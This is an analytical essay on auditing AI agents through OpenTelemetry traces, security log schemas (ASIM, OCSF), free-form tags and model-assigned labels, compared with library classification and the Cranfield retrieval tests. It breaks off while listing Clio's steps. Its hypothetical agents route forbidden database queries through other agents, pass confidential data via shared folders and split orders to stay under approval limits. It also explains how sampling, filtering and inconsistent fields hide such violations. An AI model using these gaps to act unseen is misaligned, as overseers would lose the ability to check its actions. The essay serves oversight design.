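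Agents' OpenTelemetry logs differ in how much content they record. According to Anthropic, its add-ins for Excel, Word and other Office programs send everything to the customer's collector, including prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses, while its desktop agent Cowork sends only metadata unless the customer turns content on. The assistant OpenClaw also leaves content out by default, and shortens and redacts it if the user turns it on. Splunk lists an agent's input and output as required fields for its monitoring tool. An auditor could therefore find the full text of one agent's work but only the timings of another's, even though both logs are in OpenTelemetry format.

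Other frameworks arrange spans in the right hierarchy but don't use the standard attribute names. AgentEnsemble's *OpenTelemetry Tracing Fidelity*, a design document for an agent framework, describes spans for each run, task, tool call and delegation, and carries the trace from one process to another. Its attributes all have private names, so tools that look for the GenAI names do not recognise the spans as agent activity. Adapting each framework takes a lot of engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how the project's engineers tested whether a team of AI agents could do much of this work. A program checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions, and engineers review the code. The program can catch a misnamed attribute, but it would miss a tool call that never produces a span.

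### Violations that the tree exposes

A tree works well for checking rules about a single task, including rules about the order of steps. If the company forbids `buyer-2` to delete files, an overseer can look for a file-deletion tool anywhere below `sp-1`. If the agent must search the catalogue before it orders, the overseer can check that `sp-3` ended before `sp-4` started. Both checks need only tool names and times, which a default trace includes.

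The tree is most useful when one agent delegates to another. Suppose `shipping-1` may read the staff database to find delivery addresses, but `buyer-2` may not. If `buyer-2` asks `shipping-1` to fetch the salary list, `shipping-1`'s own log shows a query that its permissions allow, but in the trace that query is below `buyer-2`'s span. An overseer can start from any tool call, walk up to the root, and check whether each agent along the path had permission for that call. The trace identifier and the parent field already connect the two agents' records, so the check needs no other join key.

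The overseer needs a list of permissions from the authorization server, because the agent conventions have no field for them. The check also raises false alarms when a company deliberately gives a specialist agent wider access than its callers. In those cases, the policy has to specify what each caller may ask the specialist to do.

### Violations that the tree scatters

Events without a common root end up in different trees, even in ordinary use. Anthropic's Office add-ins start a new tree for each user turn, which consists of one message and the work it triggers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, likewise groups its work into one trace per prompt. A conversation of twenty messages therefore produces about twenty traces. The buying agent's two 3,000-euro orders, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, would be in separate traces even if the user had asked for both in one session.

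A conversation identifier can link those two orders. It does not help when one customer uses several conversations, and the agent conventions have no attribute for the customer's account. Suppose a policy limits how much each customer may request in a day. The traces could be identical whether one customer makes two requests that together exceed the limit or two customers make one of those requests each. Only the first case breaks the policy, so the policy fails the same-record test.

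Anthropic has begun to collect this kind of information separately from the trace tree. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, since 20 October 2026 a business that resells access to the models can specify the end customer for each request. Anthropic can then restrict one customer without cutting off the whole business. Since 29 October, organisations can also group their usage and costs by the user or service account behind each request. An overseer can group traces in the same way only if the spans also carry those identifiers.

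Data can move from one task to another without any call between them. For instance, the agent that opened the supplier's confidential bid could leave its summary in a shared folder, where the second agent finds it the next day. The store would then hold two unconnected trees, because neither agent called the other. Data movement can also go unrecorded within a single tree. In `tr-88`, the catalogue search supplied the price for the order, but the two spans are linked only by their shared parent, `sp-1`.

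A span link from the second agent's read to the first agent's write could supply the missing provenance relation. To create one, the agents' software would have to store the write span's identifier alongside the file. Without a link, overseers could match the read to the write by the file's name. But in OpenTelemetry, recording the list of documents that a search returns is opt-in, so a default trace may identify the document store but not the file.

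A partner company can also split a trace by dropping the context it receives. If a courier firm runs `shipping-1` and ignores the header, the buyer's trace ends at `sp-5`, and `sp-6` and `sp-7` become part of a new trace in the firm's own log. The firm may do this so that outsiders do not control its trace identifiers, and the W3C standard allows it for services at the edge of a secure network. The service can record a link to the old trace, but the buyer would have to ask the firm for its log to see that link.

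Such a break prevents the matching in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture, and it is hard for the buyer to recognise because `sp-5` has no children whether the firm dropped the context, discarded the trace to save space, or never recorded one.

### Attributes make the format partly faceted

An overseer can also search all spans directly, without following the trees. A search for `place_order` calls to Norden Office on 12 November would find every such order, regardless of agent or session, if developers had added the supplier as an attribute. Attributes with a short list of standard values, such as the operation's name, work as facets, and attributes that developers invent work as tags. OpenTelemetry is still mainly hierarchical, because an overseer can rely on the identifiers that build the tree being present, but not most attributes.

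A facet may also hold a wrong value. Many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the logging software may record the provider as `openai` when another company's model answered. OpenTelemetry acknowledges that the provider attribute "may differ from the actual model provider" and suggests also consulting the model's name and the server's address. If a company allows agents to send customer data only to one approved provider, overseers cannot tell from the provider attribute alone whether the agents complied.

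AgentTrace, a logging framework for agents, divides its records differently. Operational records cover the agent's method calls and their timing, cognitive records cover prompts, outputs and reasoning, and contextual records cover interactions with outside systems such as databases and web services. In OpenTelemetry, much of the cognitive material is opt-in message content, while the operational and contextual material mostly corresponds to spans for tools and other services.

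The division is a facet with three values. It is useful for controlling access, since a company could show an auditor which databases an agent used without revealing users' conversations. It could also help with the confidential bid, because both agents' use of the shared folder would count as contextual, so the auditor would have fewer records to search. But the auditor would still need the same file identifier in both records to connect the two events.

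### Filtering and sampling

Agents produce so much telemetry that companies seldom want to keep it all. CNCF is the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, and its *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes a coding agent's output as a "wall of text" that is expensive to store. The Collector is a program that receives, processes and forwards telemetry. It can filter telemetry by dropping spans or attributes that match a rule, or sample it by keeping only some of the traces.

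Because a filter follows a known rule, an overseer can work out in advance which policies it will make undecidable. Removing a span from the middle of the tree does the most damage because it disconnects the spans below it. Dropping `sp-2` loses only one model call, but dropping `sp-5` leaves `sp-6` and `sp-7` pointing to a parent that is missing from the log, so the overseer cannot tell from the tree that `shipping-1` was working for `buyer-2`.

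Sampling comes in two main forms. With head sampling, the first program decides when it opens the root span whether to keep the trace, and the flag in the context passes the decision to the other programs. With tail sampling, the Collector holds the spans until the trace seems complete, then decides based on their contents. For example, it might keep every trace with an error or a purchase. Tail sampling is better at catching known kinds of trouble, but it uses more memory, and the Collector may decide too early if an agent works for hours.

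Head sampling works badly for violations that span several traces. Suppose a violation spans four traces and the company keeps each one independently with probability 0.1. The probability that all four survive is:

```
0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001
```

The chance of keeping all four traces is one in 10,000. There is a 34% chance that at least one is kept, but a single trace may look harmless on its own. To have a 50% chance of keeping all four, the company would have to keep 84% of its traces. Tail sampling does better only if each of the four contains something that the rule treats as a reason to keep it, so it doesn't help when every part of a violation looks ordinary.

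One reply is to sample by account. A hash function turns each account's identifier into a number between 0 and 1, and the company keeps every trace from accounts whose number is below 0.1. It still stores about a tenth of its traces if accounts are similar in size, but all the traces from one account now survive or disappear together. Sampling by conversation works the same way. The probability of keeping all four traces then depends on how the violation is spread:

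| Where the four traces are | Sample by trace | Sample by conversation | Sample by account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Four conversations on one account | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Four conversations over two accounts | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The conventions do little to support this. A head sampler can use only attributes that are present when the span opens. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model, server address and port as attributes that software should supply by then, if it supplies them at all, but the list does not include the conversation identifier. A company can add that identifier, along with an account identifier, in software it controls.

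Account sampling also leaves nine in ten accounts with no traces. If the hash function stays the same, those accounts are never observed. Changing it every month spreads coverage across more accounts, but a violation that continues into the next month may lose half its records.

Sampling can estimate how common a single-trace violation is. If 100 of 10,000 orders lacked approval, a 10% sample would contain about ten of them. But a sample cannot show that every order had approval, since the missing traces could include an exception. To check a policy that must hold in every case, a company can keep a short record of every tool call, with the account, the conversation and a hash of the data, and save space by sampling only the messages.

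## Library catalogues: one place on the shelf or several facets

A printed book can stand in only one place on a shelf, much as a span can have only one parent in a trace. Any shelf order therefore puts some related books side by side and separates others. Librarians spent about a century identifying the drawbacks of a single order and finding ways around them. From the 1950s they also ran experiments to see which kinds of catalogue let people find the most.

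### Dewey's tree and Ranganathan's facets

The American librarian Melvil Dewey published the Dewey Decimal Classification in 1876. Hjørland, in *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)*, describes it as the most used library classification in the world today, and as much criticized. Its numbers form a tree. Each added digit lets a number express a more specific subject, according to the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO).

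Take a subject that teachers of classification have long used as an example, the X-ray treatment of tuberculosis of the lungs in India in the 1950s. Dewey's tree leads to it like this:

```
600       Technology
610         Medicine and health
616           Diseases
616.9           Other diseases
616.99            Tumours and various infectious diseases
616.995             Tuberculosis
```

A cataloguer can add digits to the number for the treatment and the country, but only after the digits for the disease. The number gives a book's position relative to other books, not its shelf in a particular building. According to Green, in *Melvil Dewey's Ingenious Notational System*, this saved a good deal of classification work because a number was no longer specific to one library.

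S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian librarian who had trained as a mathematician, started from a different picture. In his theory, as ISKO summarises it, subjects exist in a multidimensional space. His Colon Classification of 1933 has the cataloguer split a subject into parts, assign each part to one of five categories, and join the parts with punctuation marks. Personality is the thing the subject is mainly about, matter covers materials and properties, and energy covers processes and actions. Space and time have their ordinary meanings. In the scheme's later notation, the tuberculosis book gets the number `L,45;421:6;253.44'N5`, which breaks down as follows:

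| Part | Meaning | Category |
|---|---|---|
| `L` | Medicine | Main class |
| `,45` | Lungs | Personality |
| `;421` | Tuberculosis | Matter |
| `:6` | Treatment | Energy |
| `;253` | X-rays | Matter again |
| `.44` | India | Space |
| `'N5` | 1950s | Time |

Matter appears twice because Ranganathan found five slots too few. *The Construction of a Faceted Classification for a Special Subject* describes the remedy, a system of "rounds" and "levels" that lets personality, matter and energy occur more than once. The categories also take some learning, since few people would guess that a disease counts as matter.

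With a faceted scheme, cataloguers don't have to list every combination of topics in advance. To cover 20 organs, 30 diseases, 10 treatments and 100 countries, the scheme needs 160 entries, while a tree of all the combinations would need 600,000.

### Citation order and distributed relatives

The Colon Classification describes a book by several facets, but the book still has only one place on the shelf because the parts of its number come in a fixed order, which librarians call the citation order. *Citation order* (Hjørland, 2006) quotes a textbook definition by Vanda Broughton, who calls the properties that this order scatters "distributed relatives".

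A shelf in Colon's order might hold these four invented books:

| Position | Organ | Disease | Treatment | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lungs | Tuberculosis | X-rays | India |
| 2 | Lungs | Tuberculosis | Drugs | Kenya |
| 3 | Lungs | Cancer | X-rays | India |
| 4 | Bones | Tuberculosis | Surgery | India |

The lung books are together because the organ comes first, but a reader interested in tuberculosis has to look under both lungs and bones, and one interested in India has to look almost everywhere. Dewey's number starts with the disease, so the tuberculosis books are together and the lung books are scattered.

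Books that share a value on a facet become much more scattered the later that facet comes in the class number. If the facets ahead of it have *n₁, n₂, …, nₖ* values, those books can stand in up to *n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ* separate places. With 20 organs and 30 diseases ahead of it, books on X-ray treatment could be in up to 600 places.

A company that files its agents' records by department, then agent, then session has also chosen a citation order, and that order leaves out the customer's account. With five departments, eight agents in each and 50 sessions per agent a day, one account's records for a single day could be in any of 2,000 session files. Filing by account first would put those records together but scatter each agent's work across accounts.

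The order alone never makes a policy undecidable. Refiling keeps every field, so two runs that leave the same record under one order also do so under any other. But the order does affect how much effort a search takes, and therefore how likely anyone is to make it. Part of an account's history can be lost permanently if branches keep their records for different lengths of time. If purchasing deletes its sessions after 30 days while finance keeps them for a year, an overseer who looks into an account two months later will find its finance sessions but not its purchasing ones.

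A computer can remove the fixed order. As *Faceted Classification* points out, people who search by facets can take them in any order and ignore the ones they don't need.

### Combining terms when indexing or when searching

Dewey Decimal and Colon Classification numbers both combine the parts of a subject when the cataloguer indexes the book, which librarians call pre-coordination. In post-coordination, the cataloguer records the parts separately and the searcher combines them.

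Mortimer Taube, a US government librarian, built an influential system of this kind in the early 1950s. Cleverdon (1991), in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, reports that Taube analysed some 40,000 subject headings from a large catalogue and found that they were combinations of only about 7,000 words. Taube proposed indexing by the single words, or Uniterms. Each word has a card listing the numbers of the documents it applies to, and a searcher compares two cards to find the numbers on both. The system has no citation order, so no word is placed ahead of another.

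The cards don't record how the words relate, so a search can match the wrong documents. Suppose the card for "blind" lists documents 112, 340 and 518, and the card for "Venetian" lists 77, 340 and 518. A search for both words returns 340, a guide to Venetian blinds, and 518, the life of a blind Venetian. *Partial coordination. I. The best of pre-coordination and post-coordination* (1998) blames such matches for part of the public's dissatisfaction with computer catalogues, which often return far too many results.

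Indexers devised two remedies, links and role indicators. A link records which terms belong together. If a report covers the hardness of titanium and the density of steel, links stop it from matching a search for the density of titanium. But a link can still leave a term's role unclear. Cleverdon, Mills and Keen's *ASLIB Cranfield Research Project* gives the example of producing particle x by bombarding particle y. Even with "production" linked to x, a reader could think x does the producing. A role indicator removes the ambiguity by labelling x as the product and y as the thing bombarded.

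*Evaluation of Information Systems*, a 1967 collection of abstracts from the National Bureau of Standards, includes John Sharp's review of a test on metallurgical literature. Analysts examined 85 false matches from the test. Links could have prevented 75% of them and role indicators 59%. These figures total 134%, so for at least 34% of the false matches, either remedy would have been enough. However, Cleverdon recalls that the roles and links in the index under test were so strict that it was hard to use them without eliminating every result.

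Agent logs can produce the same false matches. In trace `tr-88`, `buyer-2` placed the order and `shipping-1` booked the courier. If an index stores only a list of labels for each trace, a search for `shipping-1` and `place_order` returns `tr-88`, although `shipping-1` never placed an order. A separate record for each span works as a link, because its values all belong to one event, and field names such as `agent` and `on_behalf_of` work as role indicators. Software can assign these roles by rule, so an overseer is more likely than a library user to guess them correctly. However, neither links nor role indicators supply a provenance relation between two events.

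### The first Cranfield test

Supporters of the old and new methods argued through the 1950s. According to Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, England, neither side had firm data. In 1957 the US National Science Foundation gave his project $28,000 to compare four systems on the same documents: the Universal Decimal Classification (UDC), which grew out of Dewey's scheme; an alphabetical subject index; a faceted classification made for aeronautics; and Uniterms. *The Evaluation of Systems Used in Information Retrieval*, which set out the plan, described the four as reasonably representative of current practice but warned that the results would be strictly valid only for them.

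Three indexers with different backgrounds indexed 18,000 aeronautical papers under all four systems. They had between 2 and 16 minutes for each paper. People in 58 organisations then supplied 1,200 questions, each based on one paper in the collection. A search succeeded if it found that paper, known as the source document.

| System | When terms are combined | Source documents found |
|---|---|---|
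| Uniterms | Searching | 82% |
| Alphabetical index | Indexing | 81.5% |
| UDC | Indexing | 75.6% |
| Faceted classification | Indexing | 73.8% |

The National Bureau of Standards gives these figures, and they agree with the range of 74% to 82% in Cleverdon's recollections. The project concluded that no system was significantly better than the others. But if the percentages are based on roughly 1,200 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of eight points.

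The usual explanation for the faceted scheme's last place is its chain index. A reader can't look up "tuberculosis" in a file arranged by class number without an alphabetical index to the numbers. A chain index makes one entry for each step in the number, followed by the steps before it. For the tuberculosis book, leaving out place and date, the entries would be:

```
X-rays: Treatment: Tuberculosis: Lungs: Medicine
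Treatment: Tuberculosis: Lungs: Medicine
Tuberculosis: Lungs: Medicine
Lungs: Medicine
```

The index has no entry for "Lungs: X-rays", so someone who wants X-ray treatment of any lung disease must read every entry under "X-rays" or search the whole lung section. The chain index thus brought the fixed order back into a scheme promoted for its flexibility. Foskett (1962), in *Two Notes on Indexing Techniques*, judged that it had seriously impaired the faceted index. Clerks had made most of the entries in a hurry, but Foskett argued that a technique its supporters call automatic should work even then.

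The project also tested a working faceted catalogue at the English Electric Company. In a direct comparison, it scored 77.4%, against 71.2% for Cranfield's own. The chain index again caused most of the errors that analysts traced to the system.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Cleverdon attributes only one failure in 20 to the indexing system and most of the rest to human error. The faceted catalogue missed 26.2% of the source documents. If the same share held there, faults in the system would account for only 1.3 of the 8.2 points by which it trailed Uniterms. The chain index could explain the rest only if it also made people more likely to make mistakes.

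Critics focused on the questions. In a 1965 review, Don Swanson noticed that many of them closely resembled the title of the source document. He estimated that matching the words of questions to titles would have found 85% of the documents in a sample of 100. Any index that included the title words should then do about equally well, and spending more than a few minutes indexing each paper should help little. Cranfield had indeed found no improvement beyond four minutes.

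Sparck Jones, in *The Cranfield tests*, replies that Swanson showed only that the source documents might have caused the similar scores. Nobody had shown that questions based on source documents behave differently from ordinary ones, and many later tests with other designs also found little difference between systems. Sparck Jones considers the failure to measure precision a more serious limitation. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search retrieves, so a system could reach 100% recall by returning the entire library.

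The test on metallurgical literature gives the critics more support. It compared an elaborate computer index at Western Reserve University, in Ohio, with a faceted catalogue that Cranfield made for the same documents. The winner depended on which documents counted:

| Documents that count as relevant | Recall, Western Reserve | Recall, faceted catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Source document only | 82.4% | 90.3% |
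| Source document and others equally relevant | 81.4% | 85.3% |
| All documents with some relevance | 75.8% | 69.5% |

Sharp considered only the last row realistic and concluded that Western Reserve had the better recall. The faceted catalogue still had nearly twice the precision, 33.7% against 17.7%. An auditor's task of finding every email of a certain kind is closer to the last row than to the first. A log search's success at finding a known violation, such as one that a tester planted, may therefore be a poor guide to how many unknown ones it misses.

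### The second Cranfield test

Cleverdon's team designed the next experiment to isolate the effect of each indexing device rather than to imitate a working library. They asked about 200 researchers who had recently published papers to state the question behind their research and to grade how relevant each reference they had cited was to it. Those references made up a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students spent three months checking the documents against 279 questions, and the person who had asked each question made the final decision on possible matches. The team could therefore estimate recall properly, which had been impossible with a single source document per question.

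They compared 29 ways of indexing the collection. The simplest used single words from the documents. Others merged synonyms, merged forms of a word such as "injected" and "injection", replaced words with broader terms, took terms from an official thesaurus, or used whole phrases, which the team called concepts. The score was normalised recall, a single figure that summarises performance over broad and narrow searches:

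| Index language | Score |
|---|---|
| Single words, word forms merged | 65.82 |
| Single words, synonyms merged | 65.23 |
| Single words as they stand | 65.00 |
| Thesaurus terms | 61.76 |
| Phrases as they stand | 44.64 |

Cleverdon writes that the team had expected each added device to improve on plain words, and that many readers found the results unbelievable. Phrases probably did badly because they were too specific, so a searcher who chose a slightly different phrase missed the document. Swanson objected again, this time to how the team had obtained its relevance decisions, but two later studies used new decisions and got the same ranking. Sparck Jones, in *Retrieval system tests 1958-1978*, likewise found that complex, structured descriptions did not perform strikingly better than simple ones.

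Plain-word searches that accepted any document sharing at least one word with the question found 95% of the relevant documents. Across all the questions, they returned 1,510 relevant documents and 159,122 irrelevant ones, a precision of 0.9%. Requiring three shared words removed most of the irrelevant documents but also cut the relevant ones to 940. An overseer who searches transcripts by keyword faces the same trade-off, with far more text to read.

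Structure is still useful in agent logs. One series of the team's languages merged related words into ever broader terms, at one point cutting the vocabulary from 3,150 terms to 310. Even the broadest merger in the series scored 61.17, less than four points below plain words. Losing a distinction does little harm when searching for a document, because dozens of other words can help a search find it, but an event record may have only one field that bears on a rule. If a company merged `search_catalogue` and `place_order` into "purchasing activity", most searches for purchasing would work as before, but nobody could tell from the log whether an agent had ordered anything.

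### Faceted browsing on a screen

The Cranfield faceted catalogue was a card file with one fixed order. Yee, Swearingen and colleagues (2003), in *Faceted Metadata for Image Search and Browsing*, tested facets on a computer. Their collection held about 35,000 images from the Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco, described by facets such as artist, date, place, medium and theme. Several facets contained small hierarchies, with Vienna under Austria and Austria under Europe. Users could pick values from any facets in any order and add keywords. The screen showed how many images each value would return and left out values that would return none.

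Thirty-two art history students used both this interface and a keyword search modelled on Google's image search, half of them starting with each. One task was to find every image of a certain kind:

| Task | Found all, keyword search | Found all, facets |
|---|---|---|
| Aquatints made in France | 57% | 81% |
| Woodcuts made in the United States | 21% | 77% |

Part of the difference arose because some keyword users typed only the singular or only the plural of a word. Merging word forms, the best-scoring method in the second Cranfield test, would have helped them. During the assigned tasks, students got no results 82 times with keywords and 26 times with facets. Overall, 29 students preferred the facets and two preferred the keyword search.

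The students' task was closer to an auditor's than Cranfield's was, because they had to find everything that met two conditions. But the result probably overstates the advantage of facets, because the task asked for categories that were plainly visible on the faceted interface's opening page. The students also had three extra minutes with the facets, because that system took 3.7 seconds to process each step, against 0.3 seconds for the keyword search. On average, they spent about 12 minutes on the whole task with the facets and nine and a half with the keyword search. The sample was also small, with about 16 people behind each percentage.

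For finding pictures of roses, 16 students preferred facets and 15 preferred keywords. For finding pictures by two artists in the same medium, 29 preferred facets and one preferred keywords. Facets thus seem to help when a search combines conditions, as most cross-boundary rules require. For example, a search for orders by one account, to one supplier, on one day combines three conditions.

About a quarter of the students commented on a confusing or misfiled category. Yee and colleagues had generated many of the subject labels semi-automatically from written descriptions, and some were wrong. Misfiled images did not seem to bother people who were browsing. Misfiling would matter more in an audit, because a search by supplier would miss any order recorded under the wrong one, and the results would not show that it was missing.

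### Finding documents and checking events

Library tests mostly measure how well people find something useful, and library users seldom need every relevant document. Cleverdon could remember only four occasions in his 40 years as a librarian when someone wanted them all.

How much a searcher needs can reverse the ranking of two systems. Cleverdon gives the example of five centres that ran searches on MEDLARS, a medical literature database. The cost per relevant paper was the cost of a search plus a 20-cent penalty for each irrelevant result, divided by the number of relevant results. The centre with the highest recall, 69.2%, was the cheapest at $1.42 per relevant paper, and the centre with the lowest, 43.3%, was the most expensive at $2.13. Cleverdon then assumed that users wanted only 30 papers and charged the same penalty for every surplus one. The low-recall centre became the cheapest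 at $4.13, and the high-recall centre the most expensive at $5.30. Cleverdon admits that the second set of figures has no real meaning, but the reversal is a good reason not to choose a log schema by its score in a library test, because an auditor checking a rule about every order needs every relevant record.

The same difference affects how to search. Cleverdon saw no valid argument for Boolean searching, which returns exactly the records that meet a combination of conditions, and wanted systems to rank results by likely relevance. Ranking suits an investigator with a vague suspicion about a million records. An auditor can't use it to establish that every order above 5,000 euros had approval, because an unapproved order could always appear further down the list. The auditor needs an exact query on fields that mean the same thing in every record. Software that fills in these fields by rule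 has an advantage over human indexers, who by Cleverdon's figures may agree on only 30% of the terms for a document.

A catalogue also differs from a log in that readers can check the books it describes. If a cataloguer leaves the treatment out of a book's number, the book is harder to find, but a reader who finds it can open it and see that it is about X-rays. An auditor usually can't inspect the order itself, because it went out weeks ago and only its records remain.

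## Free-form tags and labels that a model assigns afterwards

The catalogues at Cranfield needed trained indexers, and all but the Uniterm index also needed a scheme drawn up in advance. A tag-based schema needs neither, so a company can start recording a new kind of behaviour on the day someone notices it. If `buyer-2` starts hiring freelancers through a website, an engineer can add `hired_person: yes` to its records the same day. Under a faceted schema, the engineer might have to wait for someone to add a new value to the list of actions, and until then the hirings would probably be recorded as "other".

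The drawback appears when somebody else searches the log and has to guess which tag the engineer chose.

### How often people choose the same word

Furnas, Landauer and Gomez studied this kind of guessing in *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987) by looking at the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.2. In their simulations, a system that accepted only its designer's favourite word failed users 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations. They proposed accepting many words for each thing, and found that lists of aliases could raise success rates three to five times. Durusau quotes this finding in support of topic maps, which also link different names for one thing.

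Software is more consistent than the people in that study, because once an engineer has written `supplier` into an agent's code, every order gets the same key. Disagreements arise mainly between teams, where they do the most harm to a search for cross-boundary violations. Suppose five departments each name a field independently, and any two of them agree with probability 0.2. A search for one department's name will match, on average, fewer than one of the other four. The real rate of agreement is probably higher, because engineers copy names from one another and from common software libraries.

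The proportions of shared tags can also become stable without anyone coordinating them. Golder and Huberman (2006), in *Usage patterns of collaborative tagging systems*, studied Delicious, a website where people saved bookmarks and could see each other's tags. They collected all 19,422 bookmarks for 212 popular web pages. For each page, the proportions of its tags usually became nearly fixed after about 100 bookmarks.

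Golder and Huberman explain this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles at an unpredictable value, and in this simplest version every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Drawing a ball and adding its match represents a user copying an earlier user's tag, though Golder and Huberman think shared knowledge also contributes.

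The urn model offers an overseer little reassurance, because two departments that start separately can settle on different words and keep using them. The mix of tags can also stabilize without converging on one word. If 60% of orders carry the key `supplier` and 40% carry `vendor`, a search for `supplier` will keep missing the other 40%.

A popular page on Delicious has tags from a hundred people. If each had an independent 20% chance of using a searcher's word, at least one of them would almost certainly use it. An event in a log usually has tags from only one writer, so the chance stays at 20%.

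Besides choosing different synonyms, people tag at different levels of detail, so one may write `programming` where another writes `javascript`. Some tags, such as `toread`, are useful mainly to the person who wrote them. People also miss items they saved before they began using a tag. One Delicious user first used a certain tag at about the 2,200th bookmark, so a search for it could not return anything older. That user could in principle have gone back and added the tag, but a company that protects its agent logs against later edits can add labels only in a separate record.

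### A filter that finds one order out of three

Suppose three departments' agents buy chairs from Norden Office on 12 November, and none of them asks for approval:

| Department | Agent | Tags on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | `buyer-2` | `supplier: Norden Office`, `amount_eur: 2400` |
| Facilities | `site-1` | `vendor: Norden Office`, `total: 1900` |
| Marketing | `events-3` | `seller: NORDEN-OFFICE`, `cost_cents: 150000` |

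The orders total 5,800 euros. They needed approval because the invented policy sets a 5,000-euro limit on same-day orders to one supplier. An overseer who filters on `supplier = "Norden Office"` finds one order for 2,400 euros, and nothing in the result indicates that two more exist. Adding `vendor` to the search brings the total to 4,300 euros, which is still under the limit.

To find the breach, the overseer has to know all three keys, treat two spellings of the company's name as the same, and convert cents to euros. Facilities' `total` doesn't specify a currency, so someone has to ask what it means. Once the overseer has this information, they can tell from the log whether the rule was broken.

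An alias list would not be enough if marketing's agent had left out the seller, because the list can only reconcile names that teams recorded. Overseers could not then rule out that the third order went to another firm.

### Translating logs into common fields

Security teams have long faced the same problem, because every product writes its logs in its own format. They usually fix it by normalising the logs. Microsoft's *Normalization and the Advanced Security Information Model (ASIM) (Public preview)* explains that a program called a parser converts each product's table into a common schema, so analysts can write their searches and rules once.

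Microsoft Sentinel, a service for collecting and searching security logs, has such a schema for AI agents, currently at version 0.1.0. The schema has fields for the agent that acted, the agent it contacted, the user, the model, the tool, the session and the tokens used. An analyst can search three fields at once for an agent's identifier to find events in which the agent was the caller or the target.

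However, the schema is loose. Its mandatory fields cover the number of events in the record, their start and end times, the product that generated the log and its vendor, and the schema's name and version. The acting agent's identifier is only recommended, and the tool's name is optional. Microsoft says it has "not enforced a set of enumerations" for the type of event because agents can do so many things. Teams therefore share a field for the type of event but can fill it in their own words.

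After normalisation, the three chair orders might look like this:

| Sentinel field | Purchasing | Facilities | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SrcAgentId` | `buyer-2` | `site-1` | `events-3` |
| `ToolName` | `place_order` | `order_goods` | `buy` |
| `AdditionalFields` | `supplier`, `amount_eur` | `vendor`, `total` | `seller`, `cost_cents` |

According to Microsoft, the `AdditionalFields` column holds key-value pairs for information that other fields don't cover. One query now returns agent events from every department, but the supplier and the amount each still appear under three different names. The schema also has no dedicated field for approvals, data sensitivity, or provenance relations. Common fields help most with questions that the schema's designers expected, such as which agents used a certain model.

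A parser can also introduce errors. Sentinel's `EventVendor` is the company whose product generated the log, whereas facilities uses `vendor` for the company that sold the chairs. A parser that matched fields by name would put Norden Office in `EventVendor`, so a search for logging products would find it and a search for chair sellers would not. *Map to ASIM*, a guide from Tenzir, which sells software for processing security data, advises keeping source fields that have no deliberate target so that reviewers can audit the mapping.

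### Optional profiles on top of a hierarchy

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a broader project with more structure. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports more than 1,280 contributors from 200 organisations. In the project's white paper, Agbabian (2024) describes a hierarchy in which each event belongs to one class, such as Process Activity, and each class to one category, such as System Activity. The class determines which attributes a record must, should or may contain. Attribute names come from a shared dictionary and generally mean the same thing wherever they occur.

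Many attributes take a number from a fixed list, in which 0 means "unknown" and 99 means "other". If the source lacks a value for a required attribute, the record must normally contain "unknown", so an auditor can count the gaps. With tags, a missing `approval_id` might mean that nobody approved the order or that the team never used that key. "Other" is less helpful because the writer describes the value in a separate text field, and an overseer again has to guess the wording.

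OCSF also lets a writer copy values such as IP addresses and file names from any field into one list. An overseer can search that list for every event involving a certain address without knowing whether the address belonged to the sender, the receiver or a machine in between. Each entry includes the full name of the original field, which shows the value's role.

The hierarchy gives each event only one place, so it can separate related events. When an agent calls a web service, the event goes under Application Activity, but when it starts a program, the event goes under System Activity. OCSF addresses this with profiles, which are optional bundles of attributes that a writer can add to events in any class that accepts them. Agbabian calls this "another dimension of classification". Splunk's *Elevating Security* gives the example of a query for events with the Host profile, which returns records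 from several categories at once. A profile therefore acts as a facet, grouping events across categories without changing their places in the hierarchy.

Version 1.8.0 of OCSF, from March 2026, added a profile for AI operations. Tenzir lists its two attributes, a recommended description of the model and optional details of the exchange, such as the session and the client. Those details include the participant's role. In lmodel, a translation of OCSF into another modelling language, the role comes from a fixed list that includes user, assistant, tool, agent, orchestrator and retriever.

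A profile helps only in the classes that accept it. In lmodel's copy, the AI profile applies to API calls, data store operations, and process activity, but not to Email Activity. In the email audit, a search for events with the AI profile would therefore miss the gateway's delivery records, although the auditor needed to check those deliveries.

Much of an agent's record may not fit the common fields. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, gives an example of an agent's database query logged in OCSF format. The standard fields show a tool call to a database server, but the query itself, the agent's name, the session and the model are all in a section for unmapped data. The AI profile has standard fields for some of this, such as the model, but they help only if the writer uses the profile.

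OCSF guards against loss with two optional attributes, one for unmapped fields and one for the original record as text. If a company drops them to save space, an order to Norden Office and an equal order to another supplier could leave identical normalised records. Overseers could not then tell from those records whether the rule about same-day orders had been broken, even though each department had logged the supplier.

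### Clio's clusters of conversations

A company can have a language model label all the records later, so that teams don't have to choose the right labels in advance. The model can recognise `supplier`, `vendor` and `seller` as the same thing and apply a new label to last year's events. However, it cannot recover a supplier that nobody recorded. If the text contains only "ordered chairs", a label naming Norden Office would be a guess, and an overseer might mistake it for evidence.

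Anthropic introduced an influential system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. Its purpose was to show how people use the company's Claude models without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. For each conversation, Clio extracts several facets, such as the language, the number of turns and the user's task. Software can count the turns, while a model has to describe the task.
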